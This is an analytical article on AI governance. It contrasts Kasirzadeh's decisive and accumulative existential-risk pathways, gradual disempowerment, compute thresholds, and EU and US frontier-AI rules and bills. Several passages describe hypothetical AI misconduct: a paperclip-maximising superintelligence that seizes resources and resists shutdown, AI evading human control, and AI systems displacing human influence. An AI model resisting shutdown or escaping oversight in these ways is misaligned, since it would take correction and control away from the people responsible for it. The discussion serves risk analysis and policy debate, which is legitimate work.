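# Monitoring cumulative AI risk across society versus central oversight of frontier AI development

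## Sudden and gradual catastrophe, and the oversight each calls for

Sector monitoring and central oversight are two approaches to governing the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe. Under sector monitoring, separate bodies each watch for harm from AI in one part of society, such as finance or health care, and share what they find. Under central oversight, a single national or international authority supervises how companies develop and release the most capable AI models. Which approach looks more urgent depends largely on whether one expects a catastrophe to come suddenly, through one very capable system, or gradually, as many smaller harms together weaken economic, political and security systems.

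Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, called the sudden route "decisive" and the gradual route "accumulative" in a paper first posted in January 2024 and published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. She argued that writing on extreme AI risk had concentrated on the sudden route, and that each route needs its own kind of oversight.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Both terms refer to existential risk. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish this from catastrophic risk by whether recovery is possible. A catastrophe in their sense affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, but people eventually rebuild, as they did after the Black Death. An existential catastrophe leaves humanity extinct or permanently cut off from the future it could have had. Oversight has to work before such a catastrophe because there is no chance to learn from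 it afterward.

Decisive risk is the risk that AI causes a single, sudden event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human) whose only goal is to make paperclips. It takes control of computers, factories and electricity because they help it make more paperclips, resists anyone who tries to stop it, and eventually turns everything within reach into paperclips. In this scenario, one system causes the whole disaster, and nothing else in society is strong enough to stop it.

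Accumulative risk is the risk that many smaller AI-caused disruptions build up and interact until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Suppose AI-made forgeries have left the public unsure which announcements are real, and automated trading has made markets unstable. A cyberattack then blacks out several countries at once. Markets crash, people disbelieve official instructions, and governments cannot organise a recovery they would once have managed. None of these problems would have caused a collapse alone. Kasirzadeh's own scenario, set in 2040, combines many more such problems and ends in war.

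Kasirzadeh compares the gradual route to greenhouse gas emissions, which each look minor but together change the climate, perhaps irreversibly. Toby Ord, another philosopher, had earlier drawn a similar contrast between climate change and nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons arrived through an unpredictable scientific breakthrough and a handful of powerful actors control them, whereas warming adds up from choices that everyone makes. Kasirzadeh applied this contrast to AI. On the gradual route, she suggests, societies may partly recover between shocks while growing more fragile overall. She does not forecast how long the process would take.

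Both routes are hypotheses. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques a family of gradual scenarios, including Kasirzadeh's, and concludes that their forecasts are rather unlikely. The family also includes "gradual disempowerment", an idea from Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in which people gradually lose influence over the economy and government as AI systems come to outperform human experts. In that scenario the loss of influence is itself the catastrophe, whereas Kasirzadeh's account ends with a trigger and a collapse.

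The vocabulary is not settled either. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, borrow the word "accumulative" for any risk that develops through repeated use of AI, whether or not it could ever threaten humanity. One of their examples is an assistant that agrees, session after session, with a user who has decided that other people cannot be trusted. The pattern may be unacceptable even though each reply is acceptable. Grey and Segerie use both of Kasirzadeh's adjectives, but to subdivide the risks that arise when AI becomes part of larger social systems. They place a superintelligence that escapes control in a separate category, misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

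### Kasirzadeh's proposal

For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh recommends central control modelled on nuclear nonproliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict development protocols and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risk, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector or subsystem and pool their data, much as financial regulators watch for failures that could spread between banks. Subsystems are connected parts of society, such as finance, politics or the military, whose failures can spread to other parts. She recommends combining both arrangements in a tiered framework.

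A supervisor of AI developers can also do less about gradual catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a scenario in which capable AI displaces workers until many people cannot afford basic needs. Most people want the capability that leads to this outcome, so there is little to prevent during development. Most of the work falls to whoever manages AI's entry into the economy and looks after people's livelihoods.

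### Frontier models, compute thresholds and open weights

A central authority needs a way to choose which models to supervise. The usual target is the frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability at a given time. The models that fit this description change as the technology advances, and a company cannot easily tell in advance whether its next model will fit. Lawmakers have therefore mostly relied on compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation above which a model or its developer comes under special rules. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single elementary calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes any regulatory threshold as "a simple decision rule". The regulator compares one measurable quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever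 exceeds it.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the main American and European rules based on compute. California also considered a threshold based on money, in a bill the governor vetoed.

| Rule | Threshold | Status | What it means for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | Safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) |
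| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | In force | Transparency, incident reports, penalties of up to $1 million |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for training mainly on biological data | In effect October 2023 to January 2025 | Reports to the government |
| California SB 1047 | Training cost of $100 million | Vetoed | None |

The EU's computation threshold is ten times lower than California's. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model above the threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but the European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds and change the threshold as hardware and algorithms improve. California's count includes the computation a developer uses for later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). The Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53* that the state also has a separate category for "large frontier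 developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million, so that the law places the heaviest obligations on the largest companies.

Training computation is only an indirect measure of capability. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes thresholds based on it as a useful first screen that doesn't address what happens after training. A model can make up for a smaller training run by computing for longer each time it answers, so a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training may need only 10²⁴, which is below both the European and Californian thresholds. Fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones can have a similar effect.

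A supervisor's power over a model also depends on who holds its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users reach the model through an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source models, whose developers also release such things as the training data and code, under terms that let anyone use and change them.

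Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, because a hosting site can delete its own file but not the copies people have already made. The developer also cannot force users to install a fix, and a determined user can strip out the safeguards. The same access lets outside researchers examine a model closely, and lets people who could never afford to train one adapt it to their own language or trade.

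### Different meanings of "systemic risk"

In finance, systemic risk is the risk that failures spread through a whole system, as when one bank's default brings down its creditors, so central bankers watch the connections between institutions. Kasirzadeh has this sense in mind when she compares sector monitors to financial regulators. In the EU AI Act, the phrase means large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models and able to spread through the many products that other companies build on them. European officials who work on "systemic risk" from AI therefore supervise particular models and their developers, which is a form of central oversight.

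Bengio and colleagues add to the confusion, though they flag it in their glossary. They use "systemic risks" for harm that comes from how AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, rather than directly from what a model can do. This is nearly the opposite of the European definition.

### What the two approaches compete for

Kasirzadeh wants both kinds of oversight, so the question is how to divide emphasis, money and authority between them. On emphasis, she asks safety researchers to study how social harms compound as seriously as they study the ways a superintelligence could fail. Li and colleagues, writing about a broader kind of accumulative risk, suggest why slow harm tends to get less attention. A sudden disaster is easy to picture, but slow harm has no single moment to point to, usually has other causes besides AI, and takes long observation to measure.

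Spending on the two kinds of oversight is harder to compare, because few budgets are labelled as either. A draft bill released in June 2026 by US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would give $300 million over three years to one federal office that oversees frontier developers (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). For monitoring cumulative risk, the closest figures are for resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand, recover from and adapt to harm from any source. Britain's AI Security Institute has awarded grants of up to £4 million in total for projects that safeguard societal systems. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes that money will support. Bengio and colleagues judge the known spending on resilience to be small compared with investment in AI.

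American policy has leaned toward both dispersed and central authority over AI. According to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, the Trump administration published a policy framework in March 2026 that relies on existing agencies rather than a new AI regulator. By early May, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about how quickly attackers might exploit software flaws, the administration was reportedly considering a rule requiring some frontier models to get government clearance before release.

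The Obernolte–Trahan draft divides authority differently again. It would give oversight of the largest developers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department. It would also bar states for three years from legislating on how companies build AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk fits sudden catastrophe much better than gradual catastrophe. It requires a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a model that helps to develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducts a cyberattack or takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight. A slow loss of trust in elections would not qualify. The sponsors have since split the draft into several bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported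 in mid-September that none had reached the House floor and that the frontier safety bill was still waiting for a committee hearing.

### The positions and the questions that divide them

Four positions run through the debate:

- Supporters of sector monitoring, for whom Kasirzadeh supplies the main argument, want bodies with knowledge of each sector to track how AI's harms add up and spread.
- Supporters of central oversight, such as Markus Anderljung and colleagues, want governments to set safety standards for frontier developers and to check that the developers meet them.
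- Supporters of nonproliferation, such as Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, want states to keep dangerous AI capabilities, and the chips and weights behind them, from spreading to more actors.
- Supporters of open models and resilience, such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, would sooner strengthen society's defences than restrict who may have a capable model.

Kasirzadeh's nuclear analogy covers both central oversight and nonproliferation, which are easy to confuse. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) separates them, as the nuclear regime does. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects facilities, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits which states may have nuclear weapons. Under the paper's plan, domestic regulation means that a government knows of every frontier training run on its territory and has satisfied itself that the run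 is safe and secure. Oversight and nonproliferation still overlap in practice, since access to the newest AI chips could depend on joining the regulatory scheme.

The two sides disagree about whether anyone can measure how harms accumulate. A sector monitor needs some sign that separate harms are adding up, and Kasirzadeh herself says that methods for recognising the danger point have yet to be developed. The two sides also disagree about how long a dangerous capability stays scarce. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. The buffer's length affects what controlling a few developers can achieve and how quickly everyone else has to prepare.

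Another dispute is over how much power a single authority should have. One strong authority might make a mistake that nobody else can correct, or serve the interests of whoever controls it, while many weak ones might all miss a danger that none of them is responsible for. Kasirzadeh thinks the two kinds of oversight can be combined, but somebody would have to decide when a warning from one sector should change what a frontier developer is allowed to do.

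## The case for monitoring risk sector by sector

A company can test an AI model before releasing it, but the test reveals little about what will happen once thousands of AI products are used in banks, newsrooms, power grids and armies. Supporters of sector monitoring worry about how the effects of those products combine. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes the main argument for this concern. Her method comes from systems analysis, which researchers have also used to study financial shocks and climate tipping points.

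### From a small disturbance to a collapse

Kasirzadeh describes a four-step causal chain. It begins with a disturbance, possibly as minor as a software bug in one AI model. It then spreads to whatever depends on that model, much as a small trading error can set off a run of automated trades at other firms.

In the third step the effects grow. Sometimes one AI system's mistaken output becomes another's input, and the error gets larger as more systems build on it. Sometimes the effects feed back into their cause. For example, a government that expands AI surveillance may provoke resistance and respond with still more surveillance. In the last step the system crosses a threshold, beyond which a small push produces an abrupt change. Kasirzadeh compares this to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure.

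In the third step, she claims that each disruption weakens society's ability to absorb the next, so a society cannot deal with the harms one at a time. This separates her argument from the familiar observation that AI causes many kinds of harm. She looks mainly at the economic, political and military subsystems because they are so closely connected. For instance, automation can widen inequality, which unsettles politics, and governments in turn decide which military uses of AI to pay for.

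### The "perfect storm" scenario

Kasirzadeh illustrates the chain with a thought experiment she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In her scenario, society in 2040 is in poor shape but still functions. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one. Convincing forgeries have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and attackers can take over insecure household devices in huge numbers.

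The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Faults in AI systems spread the disruption to health care and communications, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The argument depends most on the links that prevent recovery. In the scenario, a blackout on three continents leads to collapse because distrust hampers the people trying to restore order and because governments busy with their own emergencies cannot cooperate. Without those two links, the blackout would be a terrible disaster followed by repairs. Other details matter less. For example, private laboratories in the scenario's 2040 use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, but no pathogen plays a part in the collapse. Kasirzadeh puts no probability on any of the steps.

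### Why a single supervisor would miss it

Kasirzadeh finds three differences between the decisive and accumulative pathways, and each gives a reason for spreading oversight across sectors. One is that a single superintelligence causes a decisive catastrophe, whereas an accumulative one comes from many AI systems that different organisations run for different purposes. A regulator might stop the superintelligence by controlling the few companies able to build it, but the accumulative pathway has no single system to stop.

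The pathways also differ in how problems spread. A superintelligence could reach almost every part of society, whereas ordinary AI products affect particular clusters of people and institutions, such as trading firms and the markets they use. Problems then spread from one cluster to the next through specific connections, which people who work in a sector probably know better than specialists in AI models do.

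Finally, the two kinds of catastrophe develop differently. A superintelligence that acquires computing power becomes better at acquiring more, and nothing checks its growth. On the accumulative pathway, society can correct many of its problems at first and loses that ability only gradually, which leaves time to act if someone notices the problems.

Kasirzadeh doubts that anyone would notice under present arrangements, because of what she calls the "risk fragmentation problem". Separate groups of researchers and regulators study social, catastrophic and existential risks, each with its own terms and methods, so risks that fall between the groups can build up unnoticed. The groups' outlooks can differ too. In a 2023 interview Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had left Google to speak about existential risk, said his concerns "are different" from those of the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru,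 which he did not think existentially serious. Kasirzadeh replies that social harms of the kind Gebru studies could be the early stages of an existential catastrophe.

However, dividing the work by sector could create the same gaps. In the 2040 scenario, harm spreads from energy to finance and from the media to politics, so a body that watched only one sector would see only part of the danger. An energy regulator and a media regulator could each do a good job and still miss how a blackout and public distrust would combine, so much of the value of Kasirzadeh's proposal depends on the monitors sharing their data.

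### Why a warning may not come first

Another philosopher, Kate Vredenburgh of the London School of Economics, applies the distinction in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (2025). She responds to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who set out several "survival stories", or ways humanity might avoid being destroyed by powerful AI. In one, a technical limit stops AI from advancing, and in another, people ban dangerous AI, perhaps after a serious accident.

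Vredenburgh argues that neither story deals fully with accumulative risk, which she also calls "aggregative". A technical limit would keep anyone from building a superintelligence, but institutions could still become dangerously dependent on the AI that already exists. An accident, meanwhile, might not come in time. In her example, banks held less and less cash in reserve over decades of deregulation. While reserves stayed above a certain level, a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual failures gave regulators no reason to tighten the rules, and the system looked sound until it was close to collapse.

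After the financial crisis, central banks made more use of stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a sudden shock. Vredenburgh thinks society needs similar tests for its vulnerability to AI, though she says they still need much work. Kasirzadeh expects that monitors could learn to recognise danger signs, but grants that critics may find the accumulation of risks too complex to track.

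Vredenburgh also explains why caution about each new use of AI might not be enough. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, decision-makers should avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. If a hospital wants to adopt a diagnostic system, the principle permits it, because the benefits are considerable and the system adds almost nothing to the risk of social collapse. The same reasoning permits the next system, and the one after that. The principle might well recommend caution if it were applied to all the systems together, but it doesn't specify whether to assess them individually or together.

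Monitoring the combined effect of many decisions would at least be more cautious than judging each one separately. But Vredenburgh points out that central oversight has the same problem, since each slightly more capable frontier model may also add only a little risk. Climate policy makes her pessimistic about politicians taking the longer view in either case.

### Losing influence without a collapse

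In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and governments have served people partly because they depended on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the same work better, organisations that rely on it will outcompete those that rely on people, and people will lose much of their influence over these institutions.

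In the economy, people would lose their jobs and their part in business decisions. In culture, AI-generated material would increasingly shape what people believe and value, and might exploit their psychological weaknesses. The state could become an AI-run bureaucracy that is efficient but gives citizens no effective say. A government that drew its revenue from AI-run companies would need its citizens' goodwill less, and AI-equipped security forces could contain a revolt.

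This can happen gradually, through transfers of work that each make sense for the organisation involved, without any AI system turning against people or suddenly becoming much more capable. It may even begin before AI systems can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people will probably first have to compete with teams of humans and AI. If such teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less faithfully, important work could drift away from those values while people still appear to be doing it.

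Disempowerment may occur without the trigger and collapse that Kasirzadeh describes, and institutions may even run better than before while ceasing to serve human interests. Some writers nonetheless treat disempowerment and accumulative risk as the same risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* defines "gradual loss of control" much as Kasirzadeh defines accumulative risk, but illustrates it with a scenario in which workers lose their livelihoods to AI. Combining the two could mislead a monitoring agency. If it counted blackouts, market crashes and security breaches, it might report steady improvement while citizens' influence over the economy and government declined. To detect that decline, it would have to track who makes decisions and whether anyone can reverse them.

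Whether people can reverse their loss of influence also determines whether it is existential. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a process in which people first transfer authority to AI, then lose meaningful control over their future, and finally lose any realistic way of regaining it. The first stage can occur without the last, because people who delegate decisions may still be able to replace the system or change the rules it works under.

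*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit and colleagues, argues that delegation might even be desirable. People are often selfish and closed-minded, it argues, and AI with the right goals might govern better and give people more effective control over their circumstances. This argument assumes that somebody has made the AI's goals reliably match human interests. It also leaves open what people could do if they later changed their minds about those interests.

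### Could society recover?

Earlier civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or preventing others from flourishing later, so an AI-driven collapse might also be catastrophic but not existential. Kasirzadeh considers this objection and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any past civilisation, so a breakdown in one region or sector can spread everywhere. She cites COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

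The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it is weak evidence that disruption lasts. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, give a better reason to doubt that society will always recover. They argue that failures of government could once unfold over decades and often stayed local, because institutions moved slowly and different parts of society were only loosely connected. Advanced AI would speed up decisions and tighten those connections, leaving less room for error. If they are right, past recoveries are weaker evidence than they seem that society will recover again.

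Faster and wider crises are not necessarily permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every step toward an existential outcome needs its own evidence, including the failure to recover. People live in many places and circumstances, and some could probably adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. They would need to rebuild only enough to make a worthwhile human future possible, not today's institutions or technologies. Grey and Segerie accept that a collapse without recovery is possible but, citing earlier research, consider it extremely unlikely.

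Kasirzadeh's scenario explains why governments fail to cope during the crisis, but not why the survivors could never rebuild in the centuries afterward. The decisive pathway does explain this, because a superintelligence pursuing its own goal would keep blocking human attempts to recover, while blackouts and broken markets would not. A war might destroy enough to make recovery impossible, but then the danger would come largely from the weapons, and someone making the argument would need to show that AI made such a war more likely.

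The objection weakens the claim that accumulated harms are an existential risk more than it weakens the case for monitoring them. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that humanity survives. Preventing that would still be worth a great deal. But if only the weaker version holds, someone who cares above all about permanent losses would put more money and effort into preventing decisive catastrophes.

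### Does the trigger make it a sudden catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh hypothesizes that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a society that has become fragile enough. But the trigger in her scenario, a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, is large, and it might look like the kind of abrupt event that defines a decisive catastrophe.

Grey and Segerie would seem to classify it that way, because they count a failure as decisive if a clear trigger pushes a system over its threshold, even when the weakness had built up beforehand. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated traders reacted to one another and caused a trillion-dollar fall in share prices within minutes. Kasirzadeh classifies a catastrophe by the whole chain of causes, so for her the years of growing fragility matter more than the speed of the final collapse.

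One test is whether the same attack would have destroyed a healthy society. If it would have, the earlier harms explain little, and the sensible course is to prevent the attack. If a healthy society would have recovered, the earlier harms were a large part of the cause. Kasirzadeh clearly intends the second reading, and she presents the attack itself as the culmination of years of worsening cybersecurity. But the attack is so large that it is hard to judge how much the earlier damage contributed. A local power failure that grew into a global crisis would have illustrated her hypothesis better.

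If the attackers had needed a frontier model, a central authority might have kept it from them. But small shocks are too frequent and varied for any authority to prevent them all, so a society would protect itself from them better by finding and repairing its weaknesses.

Research on national crises partly supports the idea that collapse occurs when an outside trigger hits a weakened society. *Candidacy and Trigger* (2026) compares indicators for countries before events such as the Arab Spring in 2011 and the Lebanese banking collapse in 2019. The countries that collapsed had typically shown signs of high risk for at least ten years, and the immediate cause came from outside the model. But they had stayed vulnerable without measurably moving closer to a threshold in the years before collapse. The model also failed to identify South Korea and Indonesia, which had no long-standing weakness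 of this kind before the Asian financial crisis of 1997 spread to them.

These crises were much smaller than the one Kasirzadeh imagines, and none came from AI. They suggest that fragility and a trigger can produce a collapse, but they count against the claim that a society must first deteriorate step by step.

### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, a Czech philosopher, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback that makes the danger worse but ignore feedback that would hold it back. People who lose their jobs or freedoms may organise, strike, vote for restrictions or revolt. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in their 2023 contract dispute. Governments may also respond differently from one another, since the European Union has stronger job protections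 than the United States does, and China controls deployment more tightly. He therefore thinks a single smooth decline across the world is unlikely.

The criticism is only partly fair to Kasirzadeh. She allows for temporary recoveries and expects society's capacity for self-correction to weaken over time. Citizens also resist surveillance and riot after the blackout, but in her account their resistance always makes matters worse. She does not explain why it could not lead to better laws or a slower introduction of AI. Jedlička's historical examples are only partly reassuring, since he concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and that nothing guarantees society will correct itself in time.

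People may be least likely to resist AI's effects on culture. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can in principle recognise that they have lost a job or a political right, but that culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge a cultural loss. If AI gradually changed what people find worth protecting, they might think their tastes had changed and see nothing to resist. This would weaken Jedlička's argument against Kulveit and colleagues, who consider culture one of the main routes to disempowerment. The point helps Kasirzadeh less, because blackouts and mass unemployment are hard to overlook.

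### How likely is the gradual route?

Kasirzadeh concludes that there is "no inherent reason" to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. This means that nothing about gradual catastrophe rules it out or makes it obviously remote, but it does not show that the two hypotheses are equally probable.

The gradual route is better supported in one respect, because many of its ingredients already exist. Governments have used spyware against their critics, forgers can produce convincing videos of public figures, and automated trading has disrupted markets. The decisive route, by contrast, requires a superintelligence with harmful goals and the means to pursue them. But these examples don't show that the whole gradual sequence would occur, because the harms would also have to reinforce one another, outpace every attempt to correct them, and leave damage that no later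 generation can repair. Of these conditions, irreparable damage has the least support.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* puts the risk of disempowerment at about a tenth of that from an extreme concentration of power or from misaligned AI, though only as a guess. It also raises the question of whether people could deal with the problems as they emerge. Vredenburgh's example of the banks suggests why that might fail, since regulators saw little reason to act while the system was losing its reserves. Kasirzadeh leaves the question of likelihood to future research, particularly computer simulations of how the separate harms might interact.

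## The case for central oversight of frontier developers

Accumulative risk comes from thousands of AI products, but only a few companies can build frontier models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) lists three in the United States: Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Supporters of central oversight want governments to concentrate on these companies because one supervisor can watch a few developers much more closely than anyone can watch all their customers.

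Supporters of central oversight also worry that a dangerous ability may turn up in a model that nobody designed to have it. Testing before release may be the only chance to find it before others do. Harm may also come too fast for regulators that each watch one sector. If an energy regulator first learns of a new kind of cyberattack from a blackout, it can do little for the banks and hospitals that the same model could attack the next day. A body that supervises the developer could, at least in principle, deal with the model once for every sector.

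### The 2023 proposal

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, turned these worries into a programme for legislation. Their white paper has 24 authors, some from universities and think tanks and some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which develop frontier models. *Frontier AI Regulation* defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power and evading human control. Anderljung and colleagues did not think the models of 2023 could do these things yet. They chose the word "could" in the definition deliberately, because many of the practices they recommend have to begin before anyone knows what a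 model can do.

The paper gives three reasons for special rules. Dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably, and testers may miss them. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing it. Its abilities can also spread quickly to people who ignore the original safeguards, though controls on chips and weights address this problem more directly. A government that waited for a model's release would therefore be too late to prevent some of the harm, and one that stopped monitoring after release would miss abilities that users discover later. The paper concludes that supervision has to cover development, release and the period afterward.

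"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" calls on governments to set safety standards, obtain information about what developers are doing, and make developers comply. It describes voluntary commitments by the industry as a useful first step but probably not sufficient. It suggests either an authority that can punish violations or a licence that a company would need before deploying a frontier model, and perhaps before training one. It acknowledges that its definition of frontier AI is too imprecise for a statute, and that regulators could stifle innovation or move too slowly.

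### Laws, voluntary measures and bills

Two laws already put parts of this programme into effect. The EU AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that it classifies as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53 follows an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, takes its title from this approach.

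The federal government has so far relied on cooperation. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to some models. On 29 September Trump signed a legally non-binding accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, who agreed to internal controls and outside audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

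Three bills in the House of Representatives would go further. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) grew out of the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June and comes closest to the full 2023 programme. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, focuses on the ability to shut a system down. The American AI Security Act, from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would make developers submit their models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

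| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Models or companies it covers | Government power over a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and others the Commission designates | The Commission can seek to restrict or recall a model |
| California SB 53 | In force | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties for large companies | None |
| June executive order | In effect, voluntary | Models with advanced cyber abilities | None |
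| September accord | In effect, voluntary | Companies that signed | None |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee, under revision | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties for large companies | Commerce Department could suspend a model over an imminent catastrophic risk |
| American AI Security Act | In committee | Powerful foundation models, under Commerce Department rules | Release would generally depend on following NSA recommendations |
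| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | Systems with computing costs above $100 million, from companies earning at least $500 million from them | Homeland Security Department could order a shutdown after an incident |

The bills may change considerably before any becomes law. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only state laws weaker than the federal rules. Obernolte, its Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lieu hopes to pass the kill switch bill before the present Congress ends. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on the core of a federal law, and Trump has resisted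 anything that might hold the industry back.

### Finding the models that need supervision

A supervisor has to know which models exist before it can examine them. The FRONTIER Act's first criterion is training computation, including computation the developer later uses for fine-tuning. The Act then classifies developers by revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The corresponding figures for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. The low revenue figure for "large" developers is sensible because a well-funded company could train a dangerous model before it had sold much.

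The AI Kill Switch Act applies only if a company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year and offers it to others. Read literally, that would exclude a powerful new system in its first year on sale, although the Department of Homeland Security could revise the definition.

The FRONTIER Act would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the computation threshold but not lower it. Raising it makes sense if ordinary models come to use more computation without becoming dangerous. But as training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could be trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Unlike the European Commission, the Under Secretary would have no power to designate a model below the threshold.

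The June order avoids the problem by testing what models can do in cyberattack and defence, which is a much more direct measure than computation. The NSA's director uses a classified set of these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". However, the tests would not detect a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a pathogen, and outsiders cannot check them because they are classified.

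Governments also need to hear about a model early. The EU AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the computation threshold or the developer knows that it will. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register with the Under Secretary. The June order allows a developer to ask whether a model still in development would qualify, but does not require the developer to disclose such a model.

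### Tests and safeguards

Anderljung and colleagues recommend that developers test for dangerous abilities and for how well people can control a model, that outside experts check the results, and that the findings determine the safeguards. The EU AI Act follows this pattern. It requires developers to reduce the risks that their evaluations and red-teaming uncover, and to protect the model from theft. A company can meet the European and Californian requirements together, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both in one document.

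Under the FRONTIER Act, every large developer would have to publish a framework stating what level of risk it considers too high and how it tests for that level. An independent auditor would check each year that the company was following its framework. Because a company could fully comply with a weak framework, the bill would also require very large developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office explains that these organisations could see unredacted records at any time. If one found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

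The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It sets no fixed limit on that risk, so a model with very large benefits could pass even if considerable risk remained. Verifiers must also estimate the probability of events that have never happened. Two competent organisations might reach opposite conclusions about the same model, so the developer's choice of verifier could determine the result. The bill tries to limit this problem with rules on conflicts of interest and yearly reports to Congress on whether the verifiers are independent.

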